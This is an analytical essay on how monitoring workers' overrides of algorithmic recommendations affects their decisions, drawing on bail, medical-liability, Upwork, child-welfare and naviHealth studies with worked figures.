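The other explanation is *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If people treat the recommended action as their reference point, doing worse than the recommendation feels like a loss. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains would act as if *b* were 1 in the illustration above, even with no manager watching. Override monitoring may therefore add to a reluctance workers already feel, and high adherence does not prove that monitoring caused it.

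The paper's advice is mostly about how to design the algorithm. If wrong overrides of "safe" recommendations carry an especially heavy penalty for the decision-maker, the algorithm should recommend "safe" less often. It could also output "don't know" in uncertain cases, or withhold risk scores near the middle of the scale. Withholding a score loses information, but it lets the decision-maker use her own knowledge without fear of contradicting the software. If a "don't know" carries no penalty, choosing suitable cases for it makes the combined decisions at least as good as those the person or the algorithm would make alone.

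Allegheny County's screening tool only partly withholds recommendations for mid-range scores. It sets no default for them but still displays the score, which in the model can act as an implicit recommendation.

The advice depends on stronger assumptions than the basic result does. The decision-maker has to know how the algorithm chooses its recommendations. The finding that the algorithm should give the more distorting recommendation less often holds only for small penalties and under further conditions on the information. The penalty is also fixed in the model, which is reasonable for a hospital that cannot change malpractice law, but an employer that created the penalty by monitoring overrides can reduce it.

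### Recommendations as cover for judges

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tested whether recommendations change decisions independently of the information they convey. In Kentucky, judges set bail in a few minutes by telephone, after a court officer described the case. The officer could tell the judge whether a risk score placed the defendant at low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being arrested again. In June 2011, a state law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The scores were still calculated the same way.

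Judges could already hear the risk level, so the new recommendation should have changed nothing if recommendations only conveyed information about risk. If it instead reduced the consequences a judge faced for a wrong release, releases without money bail should have risen for low- and moderate-risk defendants only.

Albright used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 to compare low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law set no recommendation. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. The rate for high-risk defendants did not rise in the same way.

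Some of this increase may have had another cause, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. To estimate how often judges had already used it, Albright compared the jump in releases before and after the law at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The comparison implied that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After using this figure to adjust the results at the boundary between moderate and high risk, Albright found that the recommendation itself raised releases without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30–40%. The abstract of Albright's 2024 version had put the effect at 50%.

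A second check covered people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the score's risk factors. A judge would learn almost nothing new about them from a "low risk" label, yet their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges some protection from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the decision followed the legislature's advice. In the illustration, *a* is this reduction in blame for following a recommendation that proves wrong.

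The results are good evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk, but they do not show that its other effect was on blame. Judges may have deferred to the legislature because they thought it had the right to set policy. Following the recommendation was also slightly easier, because judges had to give a reason for overriding it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright more cautiously describes the results as consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

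The evidence for the opposite effect, that workers are blamed more for overriding an algorithm, is anecdotal. Albright cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics objected partly because the bail decision was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

The paper describes no system for counting each judge's overrides, so it is evidence about a similar arrangement, not about override monitoring. Even after the increase, judges released fewer than half of the low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, so they still overrode most of the recommendations.

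### How much blame people attach to disagreement

Experiments with mock jurors measure blame directly. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 American adults each read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

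Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on appointed medical experts instead of juries. The table shows the average ratings, where higher numbers mean less blame.

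| Who gave the rating | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | High dose, as AI advised | High dose, against AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The journal prints the German doctors' third figure as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

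Both teams emphasise that people judged doctors more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it, while accepting or rejecting unusual advice made little difference. In this experiment, a doctor who rejects the AI's advice also gives a different dose from one who accepts it, so isolating the effect of disagreement requires comparing doctors who gave the same dose. In 2020, going against the AI lowered the rating by 1.22 points for either dose, compared with 0.68 for departing from the standard dose. In the 2023 American sample, the penalties were 0.42 points for disagreement and 0.29 for an unusual dose.

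The smaller penalty in 2023 might reflect changing attitudes or differences between the two groups of participants. The German results are less uniform. German adults clearly penalised disagreement only when the doctor being judged gave the standard dose, and German doctors only when that doctor gave the high dose.

We can't tell from these ratings whether agreement protected the doctor or disagreement exposed him, because every version of the story included the AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes a later experiment that included a version without AI. In it, 652 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 others read about one who missed a cancer. In some versions the AI found the abnormality, and in others the AI missed it too.

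When the AI had found a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable, compared with 50.0% when the AI had also missed it. For cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. These percentages come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells radiology software.

Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. Agreeing with an AI that also missed the abnormality gave radiologists little protection, according to a summary by the podcast Code & Cure. For radiologists, the main effect therefore seems to be that disagreeing with the AI adds blame, whereas Albright's explanation for Kentucky is that agreeing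 with the algorithm reduces it.

Telling participants about the AI's errors made a large difference. In one version of the brain-bleed story, they learned that half of the abnormalities the AI flagged were false alarms, and the share who held the radiologist liable fell to 48.8%, according to AZmed. A radiologist who dismisses a warning from such a system is right half the time, but people can't know that unless they are told.

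The radiologist's working method also affects how people judge a missed diagnosis. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment with 282 participants, in which the radiologist missed the same brain bleed after reading the scan either once or twice. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty after one reading and 53% after two, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The second reading was visible evidence of care, although it did not change the patient's outcome.

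All of these experiments used short written stories, and their participants did not hear rival experts or deliberate as a jury. The experiments measured how people judge doctors, but not whether doctors change their decisions in response. Because every patient came to harm, the results are about *b*, the penalty for overrides that prove wrong. They do not show how much blame people assign to overrides that turned out well or have no known outcome, which will be most of the overrides in a manager's monthly report.

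### Can a penalty deter careless overrides?

The illustration assumed that workers estimate *q* accurately, but many may not. In both the bail and hiring studies in the previous section, the average override did harm. In such cases, a penalty could improve decisions.

Suppose a worker overestimates *q* by 10 percentage points in every case. Without a penalty, she overrides whenever her estimate is above 50%, even though the true probability may be just over 40%. A fixed penalty of 0.2 raises her threshold to 60%, which corresponds to a true probability of 50%, so her decisions are now as good as her information allows.

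A penalty can also help when workers and their employer have different aims, for example when a manager wants to hire people he gets on with. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that if the decision-maker and the designer disagree about how bad each error is, penalising the decision-maker for deviating may improve decisions, even though it still discourages them from using some of what they know.

Choosing the size of the penalty is difficult because the fixed penalty of 0.2 that corrects the overconfident worker would harm the decisions of a colleague who estimates *q* accurately. If a team has one worker of each type, and doubtful cases are equally common across the relevant range, a penalty of 0.2 causes as many avoidable errors as no penalty. A penalty of 0.1 causes half as many. A mild penalty may therefore be sensible where overconfidence is common, but doubling the amount by which a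 penalty is too high roughly quadruples the avoidable errors.

A penalty for overriding also removes the overrides that workers are least confident about, which are not necessarily the worst ones. A bail judge who is convinced that an out-of-state address makes a defendant dangerous will keep overriding, while a colleague who has good reason to think there is a 60% chance the algorithm is wrong will follow it. If confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, the penalty mostly deters people who know they are uncertain.

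A worker who barely reads the file can avoid a penalty on overrides by following every recommendation, so the penalty does not discourage carelessness in general. If the organisation instead adds the same penalty *b* to every wrong decision, the expected loss is *q*(1 + *b*) from following and (1 − *q*)(1 + *b*) from overriding. The worker then does better to override whenever *q* exceeds 1/2, as without any penalty, and has more reason to study the case.

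To apply that rule, an organisation must look for mistakes both when staff followed recommendations and when they overrode them, and its reviewers must judge both kinds of mistake by the same standard. The American mock jurors applied different standards, rating the same treatment as less reasonable when the AI had advised against it.

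## When following the algorithm is what looks bad

A manager who sees that an employee has accepted 98% of the software's recommendations may think the employee is careful and cooperative, or may wonder what the firm is paying the employee for. A worker who fears looking replaceable has an *image concern*, meaning they worry about what their visible choices suggest about their ability. Monitoring could make that worker override more often, whereas the penalties in the previous section would reduce overrides.

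Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term *algorithm aversion* in 2015 for people's reluctance to use an algorithm's output. Most explanations are psychological, such as overconfidence or a dislike of dealing with machines. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, shows that workers could avoid algorithms without any error of judgment, because they want their manager to think they are skilled.

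### Weitzner's model

A worker has to forecast which of two equally likely outcomes will happen, for example whether a firm will run short of cash. The worker is equally likely to be low-skilled or high-skilled and knows which, but the manager does not. The worker forms a private view, and both the worker and the manager see an algorithm's forecast. The worker then reports a forecast, everyone learns the outcome, and the manager revises the estimate of how likely the worker is to be high-skilled. The worker wants that estimate to be as high as possible, perhaps because next year's pay depends on it.

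The algorithm has to be more accurate than the low-skilled worker and less accurate than the high-skilled one. Suppose the low-skilled worker is right 60% of the time on her own, the algorithm 70% and the high-skilled worker 80%, and each worker's errors are independent of the algorithm's.

The low-skilled worker is right and the algorithm wrong in 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, of cases. The reverse happens in 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. So they disagree in 46% of cases, and she is right in 39% of those. The high-skilled worker disagrees with the algorithm in 38% of cases and is right in 63% of them. The firm therefore does best when low-skilled workers always follow the algorithm and high-skilled workers always report their own view.

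This arrangement cannot last. A manager who expects it will take any override as proof of high skill, even if the forecast turns out wrong, because a low-skilled worker would never have overridden. The manager will also think less of a worker who follows the algorithm, even when the algorithm is right. Low-skilled workers would therefore do better to override, and once they do, the manager can no longer take an override as proof of high skill.

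The opposite arrangement, in which low-skilled workers always report their own view, would not last either. The manager could then learn about skill only from whether a forecast was right, so a low-skilled worker would want to be right as often as possible and would follow the algorithm whenever its forecast differed from hers.

Weitzner proves that there is exactly one equilibrium in which a correct forecast always makes a better impression than a wrong one. (An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by departing from, given what everyone else does and expects.) In this equilibrium, high-skilled workers always report their own view, while low-skilled workers follow the algorithm in only some of their disagreements with it, about 11% under Weitzner's equation with the accuracies above. The table shows how likely the manager thinks the worker is to be high-skilled, starting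 from 50%.

| What the manager sees | If low-skilled workers always follow | If low-skilled workers always report their own view | In equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm, forecast right | 44% | 57% | 55% |
| Followed the algorithm, forecast wrong | 17% | 33% | 30% |
| Overrode the algorithm, forecast right | 100% | 57% | 60% |
| Overrode the algorithm, forecast wrong | 100% | 33% | 36% |

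In equilibrium, a worker who overrides looks better than one who follows, whether both are right or both are wrong. Following a wrong recommendation is worst for a worker's reputation. By contrast, the mock jurors in the previous section mostly judged a doctor more harshly for going against the AI's advice.

Out of every 100 disagreements with the algorithm, the low-skilled worker overrides it about 89 times and is right in about 35 of them. She knows that the algorithm is more likely to be right than she is, but following it makes her look less skilled, and being right more often only just makes up for that. Her accuracy is about 61%, when it could have been 70%.

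As a result, the firm gains little from its algorithm. With equal numbers of both types, average accuracy would be 70% with no algorithm and 75% if everyone used it efficiently, but it is only 70.6% in equilibrium. Average accuracy can even fall below the algorithm's. In an example from the paper, the low-skilled worker is right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and the high-skilled worker 62%. Workers' forecasts are right 58.5% of the time on average, so the firm would do better to use the algorithm alone.

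The override rate would hardly help the manager tell low-skilled workers from high-skilled ones. In the first example, low-skilled workers override 41% of all recommendations and high-skilled workers 38%. The override rate was similarly little help in telling apart the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied. Most of those judges did worse than the software. Weitzner suggests that reputation may be part of the reason, but accepts that some judges may just have made mistakes. The judges' misuse of details such as an out-of-state address fits error better than concern for reputation.

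A more accurate algorithm reduces the problem, but slowly. If its accuracy rose from 70% to 75%, low-skilled workers would follow it in about one in six disagreements, up from about one in nine.

Real employees don't choose at random between following the algorithm and overriding it. Weitzner answers that a worker's confidence may vary from case to case. The worker would then report her own view whenever her confidence passed some threshold, which would be lower than the one that makes her forecasts most accurate.

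In the model, overriding the algorithm impresses a manager only if the manager can see the algorithm's forecast. If the worker makes many forecasts with known outcomes, the manager soon learns from her results how skilled she is. Weitzner therefore thinks the model best suits important, fairly rare decisions, such as a treasury department's cash forecasts. A claims handler who decides hundreds of cases a month has less to gain from overriding the algorithm to impress a manager, provided someone checks how those cases turn out.

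### An experiment with freelance workers

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested whether workers rely less on AI when an evaluator can see that they rely on it. In July 2025, Almog posted a half-hour job that paid $10 on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, under the company name BuildingAI. Almog hired 450 people in the United States with experience in data work, one of whom later withdrew their data. The company told workers that it would invite 30% of them back for a similar job at $20, and that an HR specialist's evaluation would guide the choice.

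Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle". After each choice, an AI system gave its own answer. If the two differed, the worker could keep the original answer or switch to the AI's. The instructions said, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time, and that it might do well on images people find hard but miss some that look easy.

Almog randomly divided the workers into three groups and told each group what the HR specialist would see:

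- In the private group, the specialist would see only the share of final answers that were correct.
- In the public group, the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.
- In the public group with reassurance, the specialist would see both figures, and the company had assured the specialist that all candidates were carefully screened and had a good record on Upwork.

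All three groups read that the specialist would judge who was likely to be most accurate in another session of the same task, with the same AI assistance. A worker who believed this had no reason to avoid the AI. The table combines the two public groups, whose results were almost identical.

| | Reliance on AI hidden | Reliance on AI visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
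| Switched to the AI's answer, when it differed from the worker's | 64% | 56% |
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Correct in the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% accuracy | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The falls in switching and final accuracy are both statistically significant at the 1% level, but the small difference in accuracy before workers saw the AI's answer is not significant. By these figures, workers overrode about 17% of all recommendations when their reliance was hidden and about 21% when it was visible.

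The public groups' extra overrides would have done no harm if workers had chosen them well, but they did about as much harm as random overrides. Almog took the private group's results and cancelled 14% of their switches at random, which lowered their reliance on the AI to the public groups' level. The private group's average gain from the AI's advice fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the public groups' 20.3. Workers in the public groups also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, though that estimate is less certain, and the extra time did not make those answers more accurate.

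The effect lasted through all 50 images, and did not differ noticeably by gender, ethnicity, education or experience on the platform.

Reassurance made no difference, although Almog had expected it to weaken the effect. Workers who knew that the specialist had heard about their good record switched 4.6 percentage points less often than the private group, compared with 4.0 points for the other public group. Some workers later said that hearing about their record had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

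Another possible explanation is that workers feared helping to train a system that would replace them. Almog (2026) argues in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, a revised version of the paper, that fixing the number of second jobs at 30% of participants should have limited this fear, since heavy use of the AI could not reduce that number. Any such fear should also have affected the private group.

This is close to a direct test of override monitoring, because the report went to someone who could influence the worker's next job. However, the specialist saw how often workers switched to the AI's answer, which is not quite the same as how often they overrode it. A worker who rarely switched might have rejected the AI's advice or might have agreed with it from the start.

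The results match the direction Weitzner's model predicts but do not confirm its mechanism. In the model, overriding looks good because some workers are better than the algorithm. On Upwork, no worker was more accurate than the AI before seeing its answers. The workers may not have known this, but they knew that the AI was right 85% of the time and that they would have its help again in the second job. If they only wanted to show an uncertain evaluator that they were skilled, the reassurance should also have helped at least a little.

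### What workers feared, and how they judged others

Almog used Upwork's public feedback, which future employers can read, to find out what workers thought heavy reliance on AI would suggest about them. After the task, workers chose whether the company's feedback would mention their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. In the private group, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% in the public groups, where workers were told that the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more or less than average. Effort remained the most popular choice in both.

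The question was somewhat leading, because the company had reminded workers in the public groups that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers. The answers are therefore better evidence of how workers would address that worry than of whether they had it. But workers got the question without warning after the image task, so it cannot have caused the fall in switching. In a later questionnaire that did not mention this risk, workers rated confidence in their judgment as the least important quality to show employers in general, but the most important in work that involves AI.

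Almog then had 93 returning workers from the public groups act as evaluators and score 20 profiles of other returning workers from 0 to 100. Each profile showed only the person's accuracy and how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Evaluators were more likely to be paired with someone they scored highly, and they earned $0.25 for every correct answer that person gave in the second job.

On average, an extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by 1 point, and an extra percentage point of reliance on the AI lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches to the AI's answer therefore lowered a score slightly more than one more wrong answer did. Reliance on the AI had a statistically detectable effect on the scores given by 70 of the 93 evaluators, and the effect was negative for 69 of those 70. The workers had expected an evaluator to mark them down for using the AI, and most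 of them marked others down for it when they were the evaluators.

Evaluators could impose such a penalty without being prejudiced. If two people both ended with 80% of their answers correct, the one who switched less probably got more right alone. An evaluator might reasonably expect that person to do slightly better next time. The manager in Weitzner's model makes much the same inference. The penalty would still discourage workers from taking good advice.

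Other studies have also found that people think less of those who rely on software. Weitzner cites Shaffer and colleagues (2013), who found that patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. Almog cites a 2025 study by Haiyang Yang and colleagues, which found that doctors think colleagues who rely on generative AI have weaker clinical skills. Duke University researchers found that employees who use AI tools seem less competent and less motivated to their peers, according to the technology site eWeek (Shein, 2025, *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers*).

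The studies of generative AI are only partly relevant to override monitoring, because an employee who asks a chatbot to draft a report has chosen to hand over some of the work, whereas a screener who follows a risk score is using a tool the employer supplied for that decision. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) adds that research of this kind mostly measures attitudes. A colleague's lower opinion does not always lead to a worse appraisal or a lost contract. Almog's scoring exercise is stronger evidence on this point because the evaluators' earnings depended on their scores.

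### The same experiment without a job at stake

A worker may dislike others seeing that she relied on a machine even if it doesn't affect her pay or prospects. To isolate that discomfort, Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, gave a similar 50-image task to 220 Americans recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Each received $7, plus $5 if their final answer to one randomly chosen image was correct. Nobody evaluated them for further work.

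All participants had to join a short video call at the end, in which Almog told them whether they had won the bonus. Half of them knew beforehand that Almog would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare that with the average. This group switched on 39.5% of images and had an accuracy of 78.2%, compared with 44% and 80.9% in the other group. By Almog's rough calculation, the review led them to replace advice that was right 85% of the time with answers of their own that were right about a quarter of the time.

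Of the 110 participants expecting a review, 42 felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of the 110 in the other group. Those expecting a review were also less likely to agree strongly that they had made good use of the AI, which suggests that some of them knew they were holding back.

The sample was small, and it included only people willing to appear on a video call. Almog thinks this probably left out those most sensitive to scrutiny, so the true effect may be larger. The treatment also combined observation with comparison, since participants expected someone to see how much they relied on the AI and to compare that with other people's reliance. The observer was the researcher running the study, whose opinion participants may have cared about more than an ordinary stranger's.

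In an exploratory breakdown by ethnicity, the whole effect came from participants who were not white. If reliable, this result would matter a great deal, because monitoring would lower the measured performance of some ethnic groups more than others. But the Upwork experiment, with twice as many people, showed no such difference, so the split may well be due to chance or to something particular about the video call.

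Almog expects image concerns to be stronger in ordinary workplaces, where people know their observers and will meet them again. Weitzner's model gives some reason to expect the opposite, because a manager who has seen years of someone's results learns less from how often that person overrides the algorithm. The reassurance on Upwork failed, which favours Almog's view, but one sentence about a good track record is a weak substitute for years of working together.

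### What decides the direction

In the formal model in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, visibility can push workers towards the AI's answers or away from them. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches to the AI's answer whenever her confidence in her own is below the AI's accuracy, here 85%. If the evaluator treats each switch as a tenth of a wrong answer, the worker keeps her own answer whenever she is at least 75% sure of it. If the evaluator rewards switches by the same amount, she keeps her own answer only when she is at least 95% sure. Accuracy falls in both cases. With the penalty that the returning workers applied to one another, the threshold would fall to 49%.

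So the direction of the effect depends on what the observer rewards, or on what workers believe the observer rewards. The two can differ. The Upwork instructions named accuracy as the only criterion, yet workers still expected to lose marks for using the AI. Almog did not test an evaluator who openly approved of reliance on AI. The closest example is *Better Together?*, a field experiment in child protection by Grimon and Mills. Managers encouraged staff to consult the tool in team meetings, and staff were trained to recognise what information they had that the algorithm lacked. Decisions improved, and Almog suggests that this support may have reduced the stigma of using the tool. But the training could have improved decisions by itself, so the result does not show what encouragement alone would do.

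Who is watching also matters. A court or an auditor usually examines one decision after something has gone wrong to judge whether it was defensible, and agreement with the algorithm can be a good defence. A manager deciding whose contract to renew looks at many decisions to judge what the worker adds, and a worker who always agrees with the algorithm appears to add little. The evidence for this contrast comes from separate studies of very different people, and neither the mock-jury experiments nor Almog's put the same workers under both kinds of observer. When judges face election, as Almog notes, public scrutiny and career stakes rise together, so it is hard to tell which changes their behaviour.

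The observer's effect may depend on the worker's existing reputation. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) models an expert who can recommend a safe or a risky option. Under certain conditions, the better the expert's reputation, the stronger the evidence the expert needs before recommending the risky option. The model contains no algorithm, but if overriding is the risky choice, well-regarded workers would override less to protect their reputations. In Weitzner's model, by contrast, workers of unknown ability override to build a reputation.

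The expected default may matter as much as who is watching. On Upwork, workers gave their own answer first, and the report recorded how often they abandoned it. Following the AI therefore meant visibly changing their minds, which may be why confidence in their own judgment became more important to them. Under Allegheny's high-risk default, overriding stands out instead. Albright's results from Kentucky suggest that an official default can change decisions, but that study did not involve override monitoring. Almog always showed the AI's answer second, both to measure reliance exactly and to make the company's tracking of it obvious to workers.

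Whether the outcome becomes known affects both pressures. A penalty for wrong overrides can deter a worker only if someone may find out that the override was wrong. In Weitzner's model, only this risk stops low-skilled workers from overriding whenever it would make them look good. If nobody learns the outcome, observers can judge workers only by their override rate, so their existing views of people who agree or disagree with software will count for more. Evaluators in Almog's Upwork experiment could see accuracy in every condition, so the experiment shows that the image concern remains when results are known, but not how much larger the effect would be if results were hidden.

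Almog's experiments varied whether anyone saw the worker's reliance on the algorithm and, on Upwork, whether the evaluator had heard good things about the worker. They did not vary the kind of observer, the stated reward, the default or whether results were visible.

An employee could also fear both blame for a wrong override and contempt for never overriding. The safest response would be to override where nobody will find out who was right. A bail judge, for example, could look independent by jailing a few defendants whom the software would have released, since nobody would find out how they would have behaved if free.

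## Workplaces that watch and compare disagreement

The Upwork job that Almog studied lasted half an hour, but staff at two American organisations have described override monitoring as part of their ordinary work. These are the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County and naviHealth, a company that manages nursing-home stays for health insurers. Researchers interviewed the hotline's staff but did not measure how often they overrode its algorithmic tool. Journalists obtained naviHealth's written targets for staff, and a court has ordered the company's owner to hand over more documents.

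### Monthly meetings in Allegheny County

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited the hotline twice, after it had used the screening tool for nearly five years. They watched nine call screeners and two supervisors at work, then interviewed them and two more supervisors. The interviews averaged about 47 minutes.

Hotline staff had attended or heard about monthly meetings where the county's analysts discussed how often staff overrode the mandatory flag on high-risk reports. They did not know whether the analysts had an acceptable rate in mind, but several felt pressure not to disagree "too often" and thought they had exceeded an unspoken limit in some months. One supervisor believed that "someone's watching" to make sure staff sent most of the flagged reports for investigation.

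Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes followed the tool against their own judgment. One of them, apparently a supervisor, described a typical case in which the family's history raises the score, but the new allegation is minor and nobody sees a safety concern. The screener asks whether they have to assign the report anyway, and the supervisor talks it through with them because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

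A supervisor could face that accusation after a good override as easily as after a bad one, so it resembles the fixed penalty in the earlier illustration. Even a supervisor who is sure a child is safe could have a reason to follow the flag.

The researchers saw one screener switch a recommendation from "screen out" to "screen in" after seeing a high score, although the screener had told them that the score had never had that effect. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it". The score was still too low to trigger the mandatory flag, so screening the report out would not have counted as an override. The screener may have treated the score as new information about the family, but "have to" sounds more like obligation. If the screener did feel obliged, the pressure had spread to decisions that the monthly count did not include.

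Supervisors also faced pressure from caseworkers, who have to carry out the investigations. Caseworkers complained to one supervisor about reports that the supervisor had screened in only because of pressure from above. The supervisor found these decisions hard to explain because caseworkers do not see the score.

All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said they used the score to help them decide when they were unsure, so not all agreement was reluctant. The override rate would not distinguish those decisions from reluctant agreement.

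The interviews are good evidence that some staff believed in a limit and acted on that belief, but poor evidence of how often this happened, because they covered only thirteen people in one office. The paper reports only that "several" felt the pressure and "some" gave in to it, and it has no override rates from before and after the meetings began. Staff thought they disagreed with the tool less than they used to, partly because they had got used to it and partly because they had given up trying to improve it. The county's 2023 evaluation found that investigations of high-risk children had become more common, which fits that impression, but the county had also changed the tool and its policies by then.

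No document confirms a limit, but staff understood what the administration wanted, since the county had complained in 2019 that they agreed with the tool too rarely. By 2024 the county was planning tailored feedback, which would give screeners a better guide than a monthly total.

An unstated limit can suppress more overrides than a stated one. Suppose a team thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 20% and 40% of flagged reports. To be 90% sure of staying within it, the team can override no more than 22%. If managers announced a limit of 30%, the same team could override over a third more reports. A bolder team might instead ignore a limit that nobody has confirmed.

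### Written reasons and the replies to them

According to Kawakami and colleagues, the designers of Allegheny's tool wanted the required written justification to make staff slow down and reflect before overriding a high-risk flag. They also wanted it to give staff a way to report scores that looked wrong.

Staff found writing the explanations tedious and did not see its value. One supervisor thought the explanations were a waste of time and usually got no sign that anyone had read them. Some staff said they occasionally agreed with a flag to avoid the extra work, a reason unrelated to reputation.

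When feedback did get a reply, both screeners and supervisors said it could seem unhelpful, dismissive or even hostile. One worker said feedback usually led to an explanation of "why the score is actually right", with no interest in what the worker might have noticed. Some stopped giving feedback, and staff said they now discussed the tool's faults with one another less often.

The replies may have been correct. The researchers did not check the disputed scores, and workers misunderstood some features of the model. For example, they believed that more people on a report always meant a higher score, when additional children lower it. But the county had deliberately told staff little about how the model worked, because it feared that they would manipulate the inputs. This made it hard for them to argue with an analyst who did know. One supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 between runs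 with no apparent change in the information, and had no way to find out why.

If staff stop writing complaints because they expect them to be rejected, the county loses reports that could reveal faults in the tool, and the fall in complaints would look like an improvement. The earlier miscalculated scores show that the tool can have faults that staff are well placed to notice.

### naviHealth's targets

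Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people over 65, can cover a nursing home stay for patients who need daily nursing or therapy after leaving hospital. Many people get their Medicare benefits through private insurers' plans, called Medicare Advantage, and several of these insurers hired naviHealth to manage care after hospital. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. It renamed the business Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

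naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of six million earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how many days the patient will stay. Case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, follow the patient's progress. They are mostly nurses and therapists. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, explains that care coordinators can approve further days but cannot refuse them. If a coordinator cannot establish that a patient still qualifies, a physician known as a medical director reviews the case and decides. The company has about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors.

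In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT published a series of articles, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, about how naviHealth used these estimates. The series' most solid evidence comes from internal company documents. One listed a case manager's performance goals for 2023, which included keeping patients' nursing-home stays within 1% of the days the software projected. The goal for 2022 had been 3%. A presentation to a larger group of employees repeated the 1% target and showed case managers' monthly results. They met the target early in the year but went over it in the summer.

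The two targets may not be directly comparable. The 2023 document said that the calculation included "short stays", in which patients soon return to hospital or choose to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them. If these patients' unused days offset other patients' extra days, the 1% target was easier to meet than it looks, and a patient's sudden return to hospital improved the case manager's figure.

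### How a deviation target differs from an override count

naviHealth's target was based on the total number of days patients stayed, not on how often decisions departed from the algorithm, which is what an override count records. According to STAT, if the software allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, the case manager met the 1% target as long as the patients stayed no more than 101 days in total. The table applies this rule to ten patients with a predicted stay of 10 days each.

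| Actual stays | Total days | Stays that differ from the prediction | Target met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine patients stay 10 days, one stays 12 | 102 | 1 | No |
| Five patients stay 13 days, five stay 7 | 100 | 10 | Yes |
| All ten patients stay 9 days | 90 | 10 | Yes |

An override count would flag the second and third case managers, who departed from the software's prediction for every patient, but the target flags only the first, who departed from it once.

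In one respect, naviHealth's target is more lenient than counting overrides, because a case manager can let one patient stay much longer than predicted without breaking any rule. But while the monthly limit discussed earlier makes a worker save overrides for later cases, naviHealth's target also lets a case manager offset one patient's long stay by discharging others early, which gives her a reason to shorten their stays.

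Even a 3% margin left little room for patients to stay longer than the software predicted. A case manager in one of the articles had 27 patients, and the software estimated a stay of 17 days for one of them. If it had predicted 17 days for all 27, the total would have been 459 days. A 3% margin would have allowed almost 14 extra days, about enough for two patients to stay a week longer than predicted. A 1% margin would have allowed fewer than five extra days across all 27 patients.

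Chance alone could use up that margin. Suppose the predictions are right on average, patients' stays are independent, and the difference between actual and predicted stays has a standard deviation of about 6 days. The total for 27 patients would then have a standard deviation of about 31 days, or 7%. A case manager with no influence over the stays would miss the 1% target about 44% of the time and the 3% target about 33% of the time. Over 300 patients, those figures would be roughly 31% and 7%, so tightening the target from 3% to 1% would more than quadruple the number of case managers who missed it by chance.

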